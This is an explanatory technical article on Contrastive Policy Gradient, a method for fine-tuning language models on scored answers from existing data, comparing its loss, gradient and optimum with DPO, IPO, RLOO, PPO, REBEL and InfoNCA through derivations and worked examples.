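# Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG): fine-tuning language models on any reward from existing data

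## The fine-tuning problem: rewards, preferences and the cost of new answers

Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG) is a method for fine-tuning a large language model on numerical scores of whole answers. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues at Cohere, a company that builds language models, introduced it in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024) and presented it that November at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference.

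Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text and then train it to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. After that, they adjust it so that its answers score higher on some measure of quality. CoPG is a loss function for this last step. Older methods either generate new answers throughout training, which is slow, or learn from records of which of two answers somebody preferred, which leave out how much better the preferred answer was.

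### The objective and its solution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution π(y|x) over whole answers y for each prompt x. The reward R(x, y) is a number that scores a whole answer. Everything below applies to each prompt separately, so the formulas leave out x.

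The usual objective is to maximise

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the average over answers that the policy itself writes. The first term is the average reward of those answers. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, usually the frozen result of supervised fine-tuning, and training starts from a copy of it. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the price of that movement.

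Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards odd text that happens to earn a high score. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) call the penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence when developers optimise a learned reward without it. The penalty seems less necessary where a program can check the answer. Many codebases for training reasoning models switch it off entirely, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

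Since the penalty is itself an average over the policy's answers, it can move inside the first term:

J(π) = E_π[R_β(y)], with R_β(y) = R(y) − β·ln π(y)/π_ref(y)

The quantity ln π(y)/π_ref(y) is the log-ratio of the answer, and R_β(y) is its regularised reward.

The policy that maximises J has a closed form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Rearranging the objective gives J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only maximiser.

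Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and with β = 10 only 52%.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

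ln π*(y)/π_ref(y) − ln π*(y′)/π_ref(y′) = (R(y) − R(y′))/β

At the optimum, then, the difference between two log-ratios equals the difference in reward divided by β.

### Rewards from human choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people who read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to scores:

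P(y beats y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward difference of 0 means that y wins 50% of the time, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. A reward model is a separate network that outputs a number for an answer. Developers fit it by minimising −ln σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) over the recorded choices, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

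### Policy gradient and the need for fresh answers

With a reward in hand, the classic way to maximise J is policy gradient. Its formula is

∇J(π) = E_π[R_β(y)·∇ln π(y)]

The training program samples answers from the current policy, scores them, and updates the model's parameters to make each answer more probable in proportion to its regularised reward, or less probable if that reward is negative. REINFORCE is the simplest version of this procedure.

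The formula averages over the policy's own answers. Every update changes the policy, so earlier answers come from the wrong distribution and the program has to generate new ones. Training on answers from the current policy is called on-policy, and training on any other answers is called off-policy.

Generating new answers can take most of the time in a training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of that time. Its own measurements were lower, at 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on a variant with long chains of reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72%. These figures are all for reasoning models, which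 write long answers, and a model that writes two-line summaries would presumably spend a smaller share of its training time on generation.

Raw policy gradient is also noisy. Suppose every answer to some prompt scores between 9 and 10. Each sampled answer then gets a strong push upwards, good or bad, and only the small differences between the pushes carry any information. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

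∇J(π) = E_π[(R_β(y) − b)·∇ln π(y)]

With b = 9.5 the update raises the better answers and lowers the worse ones. On-policy, this leaves the expected gradient exactly as it was, whatever the value of b, because

E_π[∇ln π(y)] = Σ π(y)·∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting the baseline b changes the expected gradient by b times zero. This argument requires that the baseline not depend on the answer y, so that it can be taken out of the sum, and that the answers be sampled from π, because under another distribution the sum is generally not zero. When an algorithm works token by token, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains, the baseline may depend on the prompt and the previous tokens but not on the current token.

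REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples k answers to the same prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average regularised reward of the other k − 1. Because this baseline excludes the answer's own reward, the gradient estimate remains unbiased. With k = 2, the weight on each answer is its regularised reward minus the other's.

### Why old answers are hard to reuse

Statistics offers a textbook correction for answers from the wrong source. Let μ be the distribution that produced them. Then

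J(π) = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y))·R_β(y)]

so an answer that the current policy would write twice as often as μ counts double. The fraction π(y)/μ(y) is the importance weight, and the technique is importance sampling.

The weights can become extreme for long answers, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and small deviations multiply. If the policy makes each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more probable than μ did, the answer's weight is about 21,000, and if it makes each 1% less probable, the weight is about 1/23,000. A few answers then dominate the batch. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that the variance grows exponentially with the number of tokens, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the corrected gradient for whole answers usually intractable for the same reason. Developers can limit the weights by clipping them or by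 averaging over length, but both changes bias the estimate.

The correction also requires the probability μ(y) for every answer. As Flet-Berliac and colleagues point out, this probability is unavailable for summaries written by people. It is also unavailable for model-written answers if the model that produced them is unknown or inaccessible.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, makes limited use of old answers. It takes several update steps on answers from a slightly older copy of the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes how PPO clips the ratio between each token's probability under the current policy and under the older copy to a narrow band around 1, which removes the gain from pushing the ratio further. PPO's baseline comes from a critic (or value network), which predicts the reward still to come, so PPO can require four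 models in memory at once: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic.

Much of this machinery may be unnecessary. Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them also at Cohere, fine-tuned Llama and Pythia models for summarisation and dialogue, and found that RLOO consistently did better than PPO. Clipping was applied less than 5% of the time on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. They concluded that the policy changes slowly enough for training to stay close to on-policy. That explains why the simpler algorithm suffices when answers are fresh, but it doesn't help with a dataset collected a year ago. Answers can also become stale during training. Shen and colleagues regard some staleness as inevitable in current systems, many of which generate answers and update the model in parallel to save time.

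### Learning from preference pairs directly

Direct alignment methods do without generation during training. They take a fixed dataset of preference pairs and train the policy on it much as one would train a classifier. The best known is DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and it starts from the identity above, in which Z cancels. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the steps. Write

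Δ = ln π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − ln π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)

for the log-ratio of the winner minus that of the loser. If π were optimal for some reward, the reward difference between the two answers would have to be β·Δ. Putting β·Δ in place of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry loss gives

DPO loss = −ln σ(β·Δ)

The separate reward model has dropped out, and the only unknown left is the policy. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the proposal of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, keeps Δ and replaces the logistic curve with a square:

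IPO loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

Both losses take a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. Neither contains μ, so the formulas don't depend on who wrote the answers or with what probability.

The DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows, whereas the IPO loss reaches its minimum at Δ = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through a case with two answers, equally likely under the reference model, of which one always wins. DPO ends up giving that answer all of the probability, however large β is. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% for β = 1 and 99% for β = 0.1, so β still limits how far the model moves from the reference. Such cases can easily arise in practice, because an answer that people would prefer 80% of the time can win every comparison in a small dataset, and in most preference datasets each pair appears only once.

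Training on a fixed dataset can also produce a worse model. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested it on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. The model solved 47.4% of them before this training. DPO on answers generated beforehand raised the score to 53.7%, and DPO on fresh answers at every step raised it to 58.7%. Refreshing the generating model only once in 100 updates did just as well, at 58.9%. A method that tolerates somewhat old answers could therefore save much of the expense of constant generation.

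### Scores that preference losses leave out

Many useful rewards don't depend on human choices. For code, a developer can run unit tests, small programs that check whether a function behaves as it should, and count how many pass. For summaries, a textual entailment model can score how well the source text supports the summary. Flet-Berliac and colleagues give these two examples and add that human preferences are costly to collect and cannot measure everything.

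Such rewards are numbers, but DPO and IPO learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the scores must first be converted into pairs. For open-ended questions, Lanchantin and colleagues paired the answers with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. For mathematics, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped the prompt when all the answers were correct or all were wrong.

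How much information the conversion loses depends on the reward. If answers are simply right or wrong, every usable pair has the same reward difference, so the preference label captures it fully. With graded scores, the label omits the size of the difference. A program that passes nine tests out of ten is preferred both to one that passes eight and to one that passes none, and the two pairs enter the DPO loss in the same form. Under the optimal policy, however, the gap between the log-ratios should be nine times as large in the second pair. The conversion also drops ties, although a policy could learn from them that two answers with equal rewards should have equal log-ratios.

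If noisy judges compared the same two answers many times, the Bradley-Terry model could recover the missing size of the reward difference from the share of wins. But datasets seldom repeat a pair often enough for this to work, and it is an indirect way to estimate a number that the unit tests have already supplied.

Policy gradient methods optimise reward values directly but need new answers generated during training. Direct alignment methods such as DPO and IPO can train on any answers but discard the reward values. Flet-Berliac and colleagues wanted a reinforcement-learning method that was as simple to run as DPO or IPO and could optimise any reward using a fixed dataset of answers with no recorded probabilities.

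## The CoPG loss and how it differs from DPO and IPO

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The CoPG loss follows from the closed form of the optimal policy π*. Taking its logarithm and rearranging gives

R(y) − β·ln π*(y)/π_ref(y) = β·ln Z

The left side is the regularised reward of y under the optimal policy, and the right side is the same for every answer to the prompt. A better answer has a higher reward, but the optimal policy also makes it more probable, and the resulting increase in the penalty exactly cancels the difference in reward. In the earlier example with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 73% and 27%, and both regularised rewards are 0.62. Tang and Cohen (2025) later used the name "generation consistency" for an optimality condition that holds across all possible answers, and derived another algorithm from it in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy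 data with a single algorithm*.

Under any other policy, at least some of the regularised rewards differ. Comparing the regularised rewards of two answers with each other, instead of with β·ln Z, avoids the unknown Z. Write ΔR for R(y) − R(y′). As in the DPO and IPO losses, Δ is the log-ratio of y minus that of y′, but y need not be the winner. The squared loss of CoPG is

loss = (R_β(y) − R_β(y′))² = (ΔR − β·Δ)²

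The CoPG loss is zero when Δ = ΔR/β. Computing it requires the two answers' scores and their probabilities under the policy and the reference model, but not a ranking or a record of who wrote the answers.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues introduce the method through a different expression, a sum of two symmetric terms that simplifies to

ℓ(y, y′) = (R_{β/2}(y) − R_{β/2}(y′))·Δ

Here the regularised rewards carry only half the usual penalty. Multiplying out gives ΔR·Δ − (β/2)·Δ², and completing the square gives

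ℓ = (1/2β)·[(ΔR)² − (ΔR − β·Δ)²]

The term (ΔR)² does not depend on the policy, so maximising ℓ is the same as minimising the squared loss. The penalty is halved because differentiating Δ² produces a factor of two, which restores the full β in the gradient.

Training has to maximise ℓ, though the paper says at one point that CoPG "minimizes" the average of ℓ and, in the next sentence, that it does so by gradient ascent. From here on, "the loss" means the squared loss, which training minimises.

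### Why the optimal policy is the only solution

Theorem 1 of the CoPG paper covers pairs in which y and y′ are drawn independently from distributions μ₁ and μ₂ respectively, which may be the same. Let L(π) be the average of ℓ over such pairs. If π_ref, μ₁ and μ₂ have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same answers, then π* is the only maximiser of L, as it is of the original objective J.

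The proof first rewrites the policy as

β·ln π(y)/π_ref(y) = V(y) − c

where V gives each answer a number and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. Since c is the same for both answers in a pair, it cancels, and β·Δ equals ΔV, the difference between V(y) and V(y′). Substituting this into ℓ gives

β·ℓ = ½·(ΔR)² − ½·(ΔR − ΔV)²

The best possible value of the second term is zero, and setting V = R achieves this for every pair. The policy that corresponds to V = R is π*, so π* is a maximiser.

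It remains to show that there is no other. Suppose that some policy π̃ also maximises L. Then it must bring the squared term to zero on every pair that can occur, so all its regularised rewards are equal. Replacing R(y) by β·ln π*(y)/π_ref(y) + β·ln Z turns this equality into

π*(y)/π̃(y) = π*(y′)/π̃(y′)

The ratio of the two policies is therefore the same for every answer. Each policy's probabilities sum to one, so the ratio is 1 and the policies are identical.

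The last step fails without shared support. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the third never occurs in the data. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities, but the policy could give the third answer a probability of 1% or 99% without changing the loss. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so no finite dataset strictly meets the assumption. The theorem shows that the loss has the right target, but not how close a real model comes to it after training on a few thousand pairs.

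### The training step

In practice the method is short enough to write out:

```
policy = copy of the reference model
for each batch of scored pairs (x, y, y′):
    for each pair in the batch:
        a = R(x, y)  − β · (ln π(y|x)  − ln π_ref(y|x))
        b = R(x, y′) − β · (ln π(y′|x) − ln π_ref(y′|x))
        pair_loss = (a − b)²
    loss = average of pair_loss over the batch
    change the policy by one gradient step that lowers the loss
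```

ln π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which the model computes from the existing answer without generating anything. The rewards and the reference model's probabilities stay fixed, so a developer can compute them once before training. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) make this point about the same loss in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, and add that scoring existing answers runs fully in parallel and is much faster than generating new ones. The update line in CoPG's printed pseudocode applies the gradient operator to a quantity that is already a gradient, whereas the version above differentiates once.

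Many datasets contain more than two answers per prompt. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model, gives the loss for k answers:

loss = 1/(k − 1) · Σ_{i>j} (R_β(y_i) − R_β(y_j))²

The sum runs over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. This expression is k times the sample variance of the regularised rewards. To see this, write a_i for the regularised reward of answer i and ā for the mean of all k. Expanding the squares gives

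Σ_{i>j} (a_i − a_j)² = k·Σ a_i² − (Σ a_i)² = k·Σ (a_i − ā)²

and the sample variance is Σ (a_i − ā)² divided by k − 1. For regularised rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, half their sum is 3, and the variance is 1, which times 3 is also 3. A program can therefore compute the loss from the mean, without looping over pairs. The loss is zero only when all k regularised rewards are equal, and for k = 2 it is the squared loss above. When the answers are fresh samples from the policy, Cohere notes, training with it is equivalent to RLOO.

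### IPO is a special case and DPO is not

Suppose a dataset records only which answer in each pair is better. One can still apply CoPG by inventing rewards, say 1/4 for the winner and −1/4 for the loser. Then ΔR = 1/2, and the loss becomes

(1/2 − β·Δ)² = β²·(Δ − 1/(2β))²

This is the IPO loss multiplied by the constant β², so both have the same minimum and their gradients point in the same direction. Flet-Berliac and colleagues state this as Property 3. Their printed formula omits the gradient sign in front of the IPO loss, but the proof includes it. Only the reward difference of 1/2 matters, so rewards of 1/2 and 0 would give the same loss. Rewards of 1 and 0 would double the target gap to 1/β, the same gap as IPO with half the β.

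No choice of rewards turns CoPG into DPO in this way, because with a single fixed label the DPO loss has no finite target for the gap. Its gradient with respect to the gap shrinks but never reaches zero or changes sign. The gradient's magnitude is proportional to 1 − σ(β·Δ), which is 0.5 at the start and still 0.05 when β·Δ has reached 3. The CoPG gradient is proportional to ΔR − β·Δ, so it is zero at the target and changes sign if training overshoots, which moves the gap back toward the target.

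Fisch and colleagues show how bad this can get for DPO, using a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and a model flexible enough to set each answer's probability separately. Every policy that minimises the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, whatever β is. Some of these policies give almost no probability to the winning answers as well as the losing ones, and put nearly all of it on text outside the dataset. Training usually stops long before it reaches such a solution, so the result describes a tendency of DPO more than the policies it produces in practice.

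DPO has a finite target when many noisy judges compare the same two responses. If y wins a share p of the comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest at β·Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this value is the reward difference, so DPO and CoPG have the same optimum.

### A worked example with unit tests

Suppose the reward is the share of unit tests a program passes and β is 0.06, the value that gave the highest reward when Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained a summarisation model with CoPG. The table shows the log-ratio gap that minimises each loss for a single pair.

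| Shares of tests passed | CoPG | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 3.3 | 8.3 | no finite gap |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | no finite gap |
| equal | 0 | no winner to learn from | no winner to learn from |

A gap of 3.3 multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the better program rather than the worse one by about 28. If the reference model wrote the worse program ten times as often as the better one, the trained policy should write the better one nearly three times as often as the worse one. A gap of 8.3 multiplies the odds by about 4,200, and a gap of 13.3 by about 600,000. At this β, IPO trains toward a larger gap than CoPG does on the first pair and a smaller gap on the second.

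The difference remains with more pairs in the dataset. For three programs written for the same prompt and scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the CoPG targets for neighbouring programs are 3.3 and 10. These add up to the outer pair's target of 13.3, so one policy can meet all three. IPO's target is 8.3 for every pair, and no policy can meet all three because the outer gap is always the sum of the other two. The best compromise has gaps of 5.6, 5.6 and 11.1, which space the programs evenly because the labels contain only their order.

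A developer using CoPG has to account for the scale of the reward. If the score were the number of tests passed out of ten instead of the fraction passed, all reward differences would be ten times as large. The target gaps would also grow tenfold unless β did too. IPO avoids this problem because its loss doesn't use the scores.

### Other losses that use the size of the scores

Flet-Berliac and colleagues published CoPG in June 2024. Several closely related losses had appeared in the months before, and the paper cites none of them.

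The earliest of the squared losses dates from February 2024. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, object that methods based on order alone can place an answer next to a much better one when its score is almost the same as that of a worse one. They use the same subtraction to remove Z while keeping the rewards, and arrive at

(γ·Δ − ΔR/s)²

where γ plays the part of β and s is the standard deviation of the rewards of the sampled answers to that prompt. Dividing by s keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the training. It also changes the objective, because the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes heavier on prompts where the scores vary more. With only two answers per prompt, s is always half the distance between them, so ΔR/s is always 2 or −2 and the size of the difference is lost again. Mao and colleagues sampled more answers than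 that, and found that a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed models trained with order-based losses on dialogue and summarisation.

In May 2024, a month before CoPG, Fisch and colleagues published the squared loss without this division, in the same form as CoPG. They describe it as distilling a reward model into the policy. They prove that any policy minimising this loss also maximises J, provided the data can contain every pair of answers, and they identify IPO as a special case. In their experiments, distillation did about as well as earlier direct alignment methods on unbiased preference data. It did better than DPO and IPO on biased data, particularly with an extra term that guards against errors in the reward model.

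REBEL, from April 2024, has the same squared form but a moving reference point. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, train in rounds. In round t they collect pairs in which at least one answer comes from the current policy π_t, and then minimise

(ΔR − (1/η)·Δ_t)²

where Δ_t is the log-ratio gap measured against π_t instead of π_ref, and 1/η takes the place of β. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after T rounds is proportional to π_0(y)·exp(T·η·R(y)), where π_0 is the starting model. That is the CoPG optimum for β = 1/(T·η), so ten rounds with 1/η = 0.6 would lead to the same policy as CoPG with β = 0.06. Further rounds carry the policy further from the starting model, unless the reward itself includes a penalty.

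Gao and colleagues defend the moving reference point on theoretical grounds. They argue that when an algorithm keeps collecting new data but always regularises towards the initial model, it is hard to prove that the policy steadily improves, because it may bounce around within a fixed distance of that model. Their guarantee allows for imperfect training. It bounds the shortfall in reward in terms of the number of rounds, the remaining regression error, and how well the data cover the comparison policy. Theorem 1 of CoPG assumes that training finds the exact optimum and has no such error term.

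REBEL's first round starts from the initial model, so its loss in that round is identical to CoPG's, and a one-round REBEL experiment is also evidence about CoPG. In one such experiment, the researchers sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, kept those with the highest and lowest reward-model scores, and trained on the same pairs with DPO and with one round of REBEL. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate corrected for answer length was 44.9% for DPO and 48.3% for REBEL. The two methods scored almost the same on two other chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Using the score differences helped somewhat in this test, but the improvement was clear on only one of the three benchmarks.

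*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, February 2024) introduced InfoNCA, which reaches the same optimum by extending DPO instead of IPO. For K answers to a prompt, InfoNCA turns the rewards into target shares proportional to exp(R(y_i)/α), where α is a temperature, and the log-ratios l_i into predicted shares proportional to exp(β·l_i). It then minimises the cross-entropy between the two. At the minimum, each log-ratio gap equals ΔR/(α·β), which is again proportional to the difference in reward. With two answers and α close to zero, the target shares become 1 and 0, and the loss becomes that of DPO.

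InfoNCA and CoPG approach the optimum differently. For the earlier pair with scores of 1.0 and 0.2, setting α = 0.06 and β = 1 makes the target gap in InfoNCA 13.3 as well. When the gap reaches 8.3, the InfoNCA push has shrunk to about 0.05% of its initial strength, because its cross-entropy loss compares shares, and the current share of 99.98% is almost equal to the target of 99.9998%. The CoPG push is still at 38% of its initial strength. InfoNCA should therefore approach large gaps very slowly, but a single very wrong score should also do less damage than in a squared loss.

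Chen and colleagues also address a known defect of DPO: even the winning answers can lose probability during training. They attribute this to DPO and InfoNCA constraining only the differences between log-ratios. Their second loss, NCA, treats each answer separately, so it also constrains the log-ratio itself. CoPG's squared loss also contains only differences. This is harmless when the data cover all possible answers, since the probabilities must sum to one, but on a small dataset both answers in a pair could become less probable while the difference between their log-ratios moves to its target.

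On scored data, InfoNCA scored 7.63 out of 10 on MT-Bench and NCA scored 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO and 7.45 for IPO. DPO scored 7.38 when trained on all six pairs that can be formed from four answers, so seeing more answers does not fully explain the gain.

Neither the squared loss nor the proof of its optimum was new in June 2024. Mao and colleagues had already trained a policy on fixed, scored answers with nearly the same loss, although Flet-Berliac and colleagues believed CoPG was the first reinforcement-learning method for language models to work purely offline. The new part was an exact link to policy gradient. For any policy and any pair of answers, wherever they came from, the gradient of ℓ has the same formula as the RLOO gradient for two answers, so a formula that researchers had derived for fresh answers also has the right optimum on old ones. Gao and colleagues had noticed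 that their own method resembled RLOO, but only in an approximation around the previous policy, and with an additional matrix that rescales the update.

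## Which answers CoPG can learn from, and why the baseline matters

### How the gradient weights each answer

The link between CoPG and policy gradient appears when one differentiates ℓ. Since ℓ = ΔR·Δ − (β/2)·Δ², its gradient is (ΔR − β·Δ)·∇Δ. The first factor is the difference between the two regularised rewards. The reference model stays fixed, so ∇Δ contains only the policy's own log-probabilities:

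∇ℓ(y, y′) = (R_β(y) − R_β(y′))·(∇ln π(y) − ∇ln π(y′))

Each step raises the answer with the higher regularised reward and lowers the other, in proportion to the difference.

Now let y come from a source μ₁ and y′, independently, from a source μ₂. Write m₁ and m₂ for the mean regularised rewards under the two sources. Averaging over pairs gives

∇L(π) = E_μ₁[(R_β(y) − m₂)·∇ln π(y)] + E_μ₂[(R_β(y′) − m₁)·∇ln π(y′)]

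Each term looks like policy gradient with a baseline. But the answers come from the data instead of the policy, and the baseline for each source is the mean regularised reward under the other. The formula contains no importance weights.

If both answers come from the current policy, each term equals ∇J(π) and the sum is 2∇J(π) (Property 1 in the CoPG paper). For a single pair of fresh answers, the CoPG gradient also matches the RLOO gradient (Property 2). On other data, the CoPG gradient generally differs from ∇J(π), so the policy may change differently during training, but the two objectives have the same optimum (Theorem 1).

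When answers are sampled from the model being trained (on-policy), the baseline does not affect the expected gradient, because ∇ln π(y) averages to zero. Over a dataset, ∇ln π(y) instead averages to the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on that data would move the model. A baseline that is too low by c therefore adds c times a supervised fine-tuning step on every answer in the data, good or bad, and one that is too high by c pushes the model away from all of them.

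### A bandit with three arms

Flet-Berliac and colleagues show the effect on a bandit problem, which amounts to a single prompt with three possible answers, called arms. The arms have rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and β is 0.5. They drew 10,000 pairs, with the first arm of each pair from μ₁ = (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the second from μ₂ = (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), so the worst arm makes up 80% of the data and the best arm 7.5%.

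They trained four policies on these pairs for 100 passes: one with CoPG, one with IPO, and two with ordinary policy gradient applied to the data as if it were on-policy. One policy-gradient run had no baseline, and the other used the policy's exact average reward, E_π[R(y)], as its baseline. For IPO, they drew preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model. They measured regret, J(π*) − J(π), which is zero for the optimal policy and 0.29 for the uniform policy at the start.

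CoPG reached zero regret. Policy gradient without a baseline made the starting policy worse, and IPO and policy gradient with a value baseline both converged to biased solutions. The table shows the policy at which each method's average update is zero, calculated from these settings, and that policy's regret.

| Method | Probabilities of the three arms | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| CoPG | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0 |
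| Policy gradient, value baseline | 0.81, 0.17, 0.02 | 0.01 |
| IPO | 0.42, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Policy gradient, no baseline | 0.19, 0.25, 0.56 | 0.64 |

The optimal policy is proportional to exp(R/0.5), which gives the three arms probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Under this policy, the best arm's regularised reward is 2.5 − 0.5·ln(3 × 0.705) = 2.125, and the other two arms have the same value. Any mean of the three is therefore also 2.125, so all of CoPG's weights are zero and training stops there.

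To see the effect of the other baselines at the optimum, suppose the policy stores one adjustable number per arm, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The average of ∇ln π(y) over the data is then each arm's share of the data minus its probability under the policy, which is (−0.63, −0.13, +0.76). Without a baseline, every arm has the weight 2.125, so the update is (−1.34, −0.29, +1.63). This pushes the policy strongly towards the worst arm because that arm is the most common in the data.

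The value baseline is 0.705 × 2.5 + 0.259 × 2 + 0.035 × 1 = 2.318, slightly more than 2.125. Every arm now has the weight −0.19, and the update is (+0.12, +0.03, −0.15). This update pushes the policy away from the data, which moves it past the optimum towards the best arm. The resulting bias is small in this example.

The bandit doesn't fully support Flet-Berliac and colleagues' conclusion that the baseline "must be this specific one". Their value baseline averages the plain reward but is subtracted from the regularised reward, which includes the penalty. If they had averaged the regularised reward over the policy instead, the baseline at the optimum would have been 2.125 and the update would have vanished there too. CoPG's baseline still has the advantage of making the update the gradient of a loss that needs only the scored pairs.

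IPO fails for another reason. Its labels record which arm won, so it optimises an arm's average chance of beating an arm from the data, rather than its reward. Against μ₂, the three arms have win rates of 0.79, 0.70 and 0.47, which differ much less than their rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. Lowering β would increase the differences but could not restore their proportions, because the gap between the first two arms is half the gap between the last two in the true rewards, and about 39% of it in the win rates.

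The bandit is easy for CoPG in one respect, since the rewards are exact and every arm occurs many times. But about 64% of the pairs contain the same arm twice, which gives a gradient of zero, and only about 150 of the 10,000 pairs contain both the best arm and the second best. CoPG can still find the right ratio between those two, because both are often paired with the third arm.

### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

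In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) ask which off-policy updates leave the optimal policy unchanged. They consider updates that multiply ∇ln π(y) by a weight for the whole answer and by the reward minus a baseline, with or without the KL penalty. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the policy. They call an update consistent if its average is zero at the optimal policy.

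Their Proposition 1 requires either importance weights for whole answers, which are too noisy for long texts, or the KL penalty together with a baseline that equals β·ln Z (2.125 in the bandit) at the optimum. The mean regularised reward of the data and the regularised value baseline both meet the condition on the baseline.

The second option works only with the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, but the data still contain lower-scoring answers, so no single baseline can bring every weight to zero. With the penalty, all regularised rewards are equal at the optimum, and a baseline set to that shared value makes every weight zero.

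On the bandit data with β = 0, the CoPG update raises the logit of the best arm by an average of 0.195 per pair and that of the second-best arm by 0.208, in units of the learning rate. The second-best arm gets the larger increase because it occurs more often in the data. These increases are the same whatever the policy, so plain gradient steps would eventually lead to a policy that almost always picks the second-best arm.

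This is relevant to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. Cao and colleagues study a variant without importance ratios and with the penalty inside the reward. They show that its update is the gradient of the variance of the regularised rewards, and CoPG's loss for k answers measures the same variance. They do not cite CoPG, but their analysis covers it when all the answers to a prompt come from one source. They also connect their result to an empirical study by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. By Proposition 1, this off-policy interpretation holds for old answers only if the KL penalty stays on, and many developers of reasoning models switch it off.

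The argument also assumes deterministic transitions, meaning that the current text and the next token fully determine the next state. This is true while a model writes a single answer. In a conversation, a person might reply in several ways, so the regularised rewards at the optimum are equal only on average. The update then generally changes the policy even when it is already optimal.

### Coverage

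Consistency concerns the optimum and leaves open how close a policy trained on finite data comes to it. Cao and colleagues bound the shortfall for the policy π̂ that minimises the variance loss on n prompts. Up to a constant factor, and with probability at least 1 − ζ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (H + B)·√((1 + C)·ln(|Π|/ζ)/n)

H is the length of an answer in tokens, and each token adds at most 1 to the reward. B limits the size of β times the log-ratio, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, which must include π*. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound.

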